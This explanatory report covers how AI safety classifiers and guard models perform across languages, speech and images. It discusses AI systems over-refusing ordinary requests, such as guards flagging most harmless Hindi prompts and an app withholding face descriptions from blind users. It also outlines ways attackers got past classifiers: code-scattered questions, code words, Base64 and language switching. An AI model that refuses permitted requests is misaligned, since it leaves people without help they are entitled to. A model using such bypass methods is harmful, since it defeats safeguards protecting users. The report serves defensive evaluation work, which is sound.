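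Translators built on chatbots also sometimes refuse to translate toxic text. Extra training on translation reduced the refusals in Llama 3.1 8B, but it could also make detection less accurate in low-resource languages. A service therefore needs a rule for messages its translator refuses. Blocking them leaves someone who pastes in a threat they have received and asks for advice without an answer, while letting them through unchecked also lets attackers through. Trying a second translator is slower but avoids both problems.

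Decoding a Base64 message is much easier than transcribing speech, because the message has only one correct decoding. A transcript leaves out tone, and transcribing a live conversation adds a delay that users will notice. Luo and colleagues describe defences for audio models in general as limited, reactive and well behind the attacks.

### Guard models for many languages

A guard model is a classifier built from a language model, and several developers have trained guards on many languages. PolyGuard was trained on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of guards from Alibaba's Qwen team that supports 119 languages. The table shows F1 scores on RTP-LX, a multilingual set of toxic prompts. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 100.

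| Guard | English | Average of 30 less common languages |
|---|---|---|
| NemoGuard 8B | 95.4 | 35.7 |
| WildGuard 7B | 93.9 | 37.5 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | 91.2 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 92.1 | 83.9 |

Someone choosing a guard by its English score would pick NemoGuard, which is nearly useless in the other languages. Multilingual training lowers the English score by a few points but removes most of the gap between English and the other languages. This is impressive because almost half of the training data was in Chinese and English, and the Qwen team used machine translation to extend it to only 15 more languages.

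A guard model's strictness setting matters as well as its training. Qwen3Guard classifies borderline prompts as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode. Switching from strict to loose lowers its score by 17 points in English and by 40 in the 30 other languages. A company that loosened the guard after testing it in English would lose much more protection in other languages than it expected.

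African languages remain difficult for guard models. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark based on policies for African languages, found that every family of guard it tested scored highest in English. Local data may help more than extra translation. Lemofouet and colleagues describe LionGuard 2, a small guard for Singapore trained on Singlish, the local mixture of English with other languages. It beat commercial moderation services across 17 benchmarks, and its developers found that carelessly translated training data made it worse.

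### Reading the model's own activations

Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, avoided the cost of a separate guard by building a small classifier on the main model's activations. They first looked for the layer where languages resemble each other most, using the score

U = average similarity of a sentence and its own translation − average similarity of a sentence and the translation of a different sentence

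U is the similarity between translations minus the similarity between unrelated sentences, so similarities of 0.8 and 0.3 give a U of 0.5. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, U peaked at layer 57 of 81. A classifier trained at that layer on 37 of 73 languages and ciphers was right on average 86.2% of the time in the 53 natural languages and 73.1% in the 20 ciphers. Similar classifiers built on other models reached 88.3% for images and 93.1% for audio. The text classifier took 0.04 seconds on a job that took the fastest separate guard 4.85 seconds.

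Those accuracy figures can mislead, because many of the test sets contain only harmful prompts, and over-blocking doesn't lower the score on those sets. Another guard in the comparison flagged almost nothing and scored close to zero on five of the seven translated English sets. It scored about 50% on the other two, which evidently contain harmless text as well. OmniGuard's large lead disappears on those two sets, where it averaged 75.9% and PolyGuard averaged 77.4%.

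OmniGuard also caught over 98% of harmful requests in pictures where the text was rotated, mirrored or otherwise disguised, but only 0.4% when the picture showed Base64. Converting the picture to plain text first should fix that, with one program reading the characters and another decoding them. Using OmniGuard and conversion together works better than using either alone.

A different system, also called *OmniGuard* (2025), and *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) are separate guards that each read text, images, video and audio. GuardReasoner-Omni averages 86.4% on prompts but 72.9% on replies, so a service that relies on checking replies has a weaker safeguard than the prompt score suggests.

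### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic's 2025 paper *Constitutional Classifiers* describes classifiers trained on artificial examples. A language model writes harmful and harmless requests and answers, using a "constitution" that lists permitted and restricted topics. Anthropic then translates the examples, paraphrases them, adds known jailbreaks, or combines several of these changes. This varies the form but keeps the meaning, so the classifier is less likely to depend on plain English.

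The first version checked requests and replies separately. Attackers got past it by scattering a harmful question through a harmless-looking piece of code, or by having the model use code words that made sense only to someone who had seen the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a later version that reads each reply together with its request. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the old design and two in 226,000 against the new one. The new rate is about half the old one, but with only two cases the difference could easily be due to chance.

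The final system also uses the model's activations. A probe that needs very little computing power multiplies them by learned weights and converts the sum into a probability of harm. Only suspicious exchanges go on to a larger check. This design uses less than a fortieth of the computing power of the single combined classifier. In over 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody got answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's.

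A probe like this suits unusual channels because the model turns every input, whether speech, pictures or Hausa, into activations. But it can detect only what the model represents internally, and small open models only partly represent harm in languages such as Yoruba. The system is also narrow, covering mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

It refuses only 0.05% of production traffic, but that average could stay the same even if it refused half of all exchanges in a language that makes up 0.1% of traffic.

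### Guards for agents

Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, tested guards that approve or block each action an AI agent proposes. They translated the user's request into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic but kept the actions, web pages and correct verdicts the same, so any consistent change in a guard's verdicts must come from the language of the request. As controls, they reworded the requests in English and made a meaningless change to the spacing.

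Most of the strongest models' results barely changed. Medium-sized open guards blocked more harmless actions, and Nemotron 3.5 30B's false alarm rate rose by 5.0 percentage points in Amharic. Some of the smallest models missed more attacks instead. Nemotron Nano 9B's detection rate fell by 7.4 percentage points in Amharic, which means it missed about 26 more of the 352 unsafe actions.

Gemini 3.8 Flash had the best result, giving the same verdict in every language, but it also gave the same verdict when the researchers withheld the request. A guard that ignores the request isn't affected by the language it's written in, but also can't detect that the user never asked for the action.

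The test used only 58 different requests, and a few long ones accounted for most of the changes in the guards' decisions. For one request, a guard blocked 12% of the steps when the request was in English and 92% when it was in Turkish. Most changes occurred where the agent's notes repeated the request in English, so the guards may have been reacting to the mismatch between a Turkish request and English notes. If so, translating the request into English before the guard reads it should help.

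### The same defences in ten languages

*Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) tested two simple defences on six models. One was a prompt telling the model to check its own answer for harm. The table shows the share of 200 harmful requests that got an unsafe answer before and after adding this prompt, calculated from the relative changes the study reports. The jailbreak is a fixed text that pushes the model to comply.

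| Model and request | English | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, jailbreak | 15.0% → 0.5% | 82.0% → 25.0% | 37.5% → 3.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, jailbreak | 0% → 0% | 13.0% → 0% | 47.5% → 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, jailbreak | 47.5% → 84.5% | 87.5% → 84.0% | 85.5% → 87.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, plain request | 11.5% → 27.5% | 44.5% → 36.0% | 17.0% → 3.0% |

The same one-sentence self-check instruction nearly closed the gap in Claude, left a large one in GPT-4o and made two models much worse in English. A company that tested it on one model in one language would learn almost nothing about its effect on other models and languages. Qwen's improvement in Swahili may not be real, because the longer prompt could have confused the model into giving invalid answers, which the study left out. All the requests were harmful, so the study doesn't show how many harmless ones the self-check would have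 blocked.

The other defence was a small classifier that checked the model's answers. It was trained on one model's replies to plain requests and worked about as well on replies to jailbreaks, with F1 scores up to 0.89. On other models' replies to plain requests, the best score fell to 0.68. The classifier still caught 89% of the bad answers, but 45% of the answers it flagged were fine. The languages with the best and worst results varied with the classifier's design.

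### Limiting what a weak channel can do

A developer that does not want to wait for a better classifier can open the channel for most purposes and withhold the abilities that could do the most damage. For example, an Igala speaker could ask about school work, recipes or a sick child from the first day, but an agent working in Igala could not yet move money.

Limits on actions are more dependable than limits on topics. The system can only block questions about explosives in Igala if it recognises them, which it does badly. Removing the payment tool from the conversation requires no understanding of what anyone wrote. Asking the user to confirm an action is less restrictive and can also work well, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol. The confirmation request has to be in Igala, or the user will approve it without understanding it.

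The limit should last for the whole conversation. Otherwise an attacker could plant instructions in Igala, then switch to English to get the payment tool back. This burdens people who regularly mix languages, as many do in much of Africa and Asia. For the highest-risk subjects, the developer can pass requests to a less capable model, as Anthropic's fallback does, but this again depends on recognising the subject.

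These measures give some people a worse service, which is tolerable for a few months but not permanently. A developer should announce in advance which test result will end the limit, because it has little commercial reason to hurry for a language that brings in 0.1% of its revenue.

### Why equal blocking is not parity

Suppose a developer sets out to block 90% of harmful requests in every channel. A classifier gives each request a score and flags everything above a threshold. Assume that harmful and harmless requests each have normally distributed scores (the usual bell curve) with the same spread. If d is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, then catching 90% of harmful requests means that

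share of harmless requests flagged = Φ(1.28 − d)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. The classifier in this example separates the two groups by three standard deviations in typed English and by two in another channel.

| Channel and aim | d | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed English | 3 | 90% | 4.3% |
| Other channel, same blocking | 2 | 90% | 23.6% |
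| Other channel, same false alarms | 2 | 61% | 4.3% |

The first two rows are equal on harmful requests, but people on the second channel have more than five times as many harmless requests flagged. A report on harmful requests alone would not show this difference. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the developer has to increase d, which takes better training data or a better conversion.

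Something very like the second row happens in practice. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from Astroware AI, describes two open guards trained in 46 languages. For an early version, the company translated only harmful examples. The guard came to treat non-Latin writing as a sign of danger, and classified the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as unsafe with near certainty. Astroware then translated matched pairs of harmful and harmless examples on the same topic, and disguised examples of both kinds with encodings such as Base64. These are the results after the fix.

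| Languages | Harm missed, small guard | Harmless flagged, small guard | Harm missed, large guard | Harmless flagged, large guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.3% | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| European and Semitic | 1.0% | 16.2% | 1.3% | 12.7% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 1.4% | 22.5% | 1.9% | 17.6% |
| Arabic script | 2.0% | 22.9% | 2.6% | 17.8% |
| Indic | 5.8% | 68.5% | 9.3% | 60.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 8.7% | 62.7% | 12.0% | 52.6% |

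The small guard catches 94% of harmful prompts in the Indic group but also flags over two thirds of the harmless ones. These are test prompts, many on sensitive subjects, so the guard would probably flag a smaller share of harmless everyday messages.

The group names are misleading, too. The report's overall averages match what the 17 languages of PolyGuardPrompts, an outside test set, would produce. That set includes only one Indic language and one Southeast Asian language, so the two worst rows probably describe only Hindi and Thai, neither of which is obscure.

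Astroware blames a shortage of harmful training examples in the two groups, but its own figures don't support this. Harmful examples made up 28.7% of the Indic training data but only 25.4% of the Chinese, Japanese and Korean data, where the guard did far better.

A second check can reduce the harm to users. Suppose the small guard sends the prompts it flags to a better classifier instead of blocking them. If that classifier wrongly blocks 5% of the harmless prompts it receives, the share of harmless Hindi prompts refused falls from 68.5% to 3.4%. If it also catches 95% of the harmful prompts it receives, the system still stops 89% of all harmful prompts. Hindi speakers would wait for the slower check about three times as often as English speakers, which is annoying but much better than a refusal.

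### Dialects, accents and impaired speech

Error rates can also differ between dialects of the same language. Maarten Sap and colleagues reported in 2019 that classifiers trained on widely used collections of tweets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. A guard with the same bias would refuse more harmless requests written in that dialect, and reporting a single error rate for English would hide the difference.

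With speech, errors can start in transcription, before the classifier receives any text. In 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested speech recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Americans. The systems got 35% of words wrong on average for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. In 2021, Jordan Green and colleagues reported that a standard recogniser had a median word error rate of 31% among 432 people with speech disorders. Adapting the recogniser to each person's voice reduced the rate to 4.6%.

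A wrong word doesn't always change the meaning, so these rates can't be used directly in the convert-and-check calculation. Suppose a transcript keeps the relevant meaning 95% of the time for one group of speakers and 80% for another. The classifier that catches 95% of harmful typed requests would then catch about 90% of harmful spoken requests from the first group and 76% from the second.

The errors can also make a harmless request look harmful. Koenecke and other colleagues found in 2024 that about 1% of transcripts by Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, contained phrases that nobody had spoken. About 38% of those phrases were harmful, for example because they described violence. Invented phrases were more common in recordings with long pauses, which are typical of people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Someone who pauses to find a word could have a harmless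 request blocked because the transcript describes violence they never mentioned.

Adapting the recogniser to the speaker would improve both safety and convenience, though it means collecting recordings of a disabled person's voice. The system can also show or read back the transcript before refusing, so the user can correct any errors.

### Be My Eyes and the description of faces

Even equal rates of over-refusal can harm some users more than others. Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers, began testing photo descriptions by OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. Early users could ask what people looked like, but the app later began withholding information about faces, with privacy as the stated reason. Jonathan Mosen, a blind user from New Zealand, told The New York Times that he was disappointed and felt he should have the same access to information as a sighted person.

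OpenAI had real reasons for the restriction. The model could name some public figures, and a tool that named strangers would help stalkers. Some places, including Illinois and the European Union, restrict the use of biometric data. The model might also misjudge someone's gender or mood.

These reasons don't all support the same rule. Naming a stranger can harm the stranger, and sighted people can't do it by looking. Describing a smile tells a blind person what sighted people in the room can already see. Guesses about mood can be wrong, but they can be labelled as guesses. The sensible safeguard blocks naming and allows description. In September 2023, OpenAI said it was working on describing faces without identifying people by name.

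A sighted user who gets a refusal can look at the photo. A test that counted refusals would give both users the same score.

### What accessibility law requires

The European Accessibility Act, an EU directive whose rules have applied since June 2025, covers products such as computers and smartphones, and consumer services such as banking, online shopping and e-books. The directive doesn't name chatbots, so a general-purpose one may fall outside it. But a bank that serves its customers through a chatbot must make the chatbot accessible. Covered services must also provide information through more than one sense.

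The directive does not forbid a company from withdrawing a feature, provided the service stays accessible. A bank could switch off its voice assistant if blind customers could do the same things on a website that worked with their screen readers. If the change left disabled customers without a usable way to access the service, the bank would have to fix the problem or rely on an exception.

The main exceptions are for requirements that would fundamentally alter the service or impose a disproportionate burden, and the company has to document its reasoning. The directive's preamble rules out lack of priority, time or knowledge as an excuse. Not having tested the safeguards on speech yet would probably count as all three. Very small service companies are exempt.

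In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act requires businesses open to the public to communicate effectively with disabled customers, with similar exceptions. Courts disagree about whether it covers businesses that exist only online. The Act's regulations allow genuine safety requirements, but these must be based on actual risks, not speculation or generalisations about disabled people. A developer with measured rates of harmful answers would therefore be in a much stronger position than one with a vague worry about voice.

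Neither law helps the Igala speaker, because speaking Igala isn't a disability.

### A parity test

*BabelSafe* (2026) compares guard models on both harmful prompts caught and harmless prompts flagged. The same idea works for a complete service:

1. List every channel that users can reach, including combinations such as spoken Hausa and any fallback model.
2. Write 200 pairs of requests, each with a harmful and a harmless version on the same subject. Local speakers should add pairs about local harms, and the tester should report those separately.
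3. Put the same pairs through each channel and change nothing else. Have people check the translations. For speech, record real speakers, including people with strong accents and speech impairments.
4. Test the service as users receive it, with its classifiers and system prompt on. Run the main channel twice to see how much results vary by chance.
5. Sort the replies into harmful, refused, useless and useful. Use one grading standard, and have speakers of each language regrade a sample.
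6. Publish the share of harmful answers and the share of harmless requests refused for each channel, with margins of error and the difference from the main channel.

In Demirkiran and Ernstberger's experiment, one guard changed 12.1% of its verdicts when the request was in Swahili. It also changed about 1.6% in a second run where only the spacing was different, so language accounts for about 10.5 percentage points. Without the second run, the whole 12.1% would have been attributed to language.

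With 200 harmless requests, a measured refusal rate of 5% has a margin of error of about three percentage points. If none of the 200 harmful requests succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. Grading all 400 replies at two minutes each takes about 13 hours per channel, which is a manageable workload for any company that sells the channel.

The results might look like this, with invented figures.

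| Channel | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused | Useless replies to harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed English | 2% | 4% | 1% |
| Clear speech | 3% | 5% | 2% |
| Slurred speech | 2% | 24% | 10% |
| Typed Hausa | 14% | 5% | 6% |
| Typed Igala | 2% | 6% | 55% |

A test with only harmful requests would find a problem only in Hausa. Hausa does need better harm detection, and limits on what agents can do until that is in place. Slurred speech needs a better recogniser, and a stricter classifier would make things worse. Igala looks safe only because the model hardly understands it, so the developer should repeat the Igala test before releasing a more capable model.
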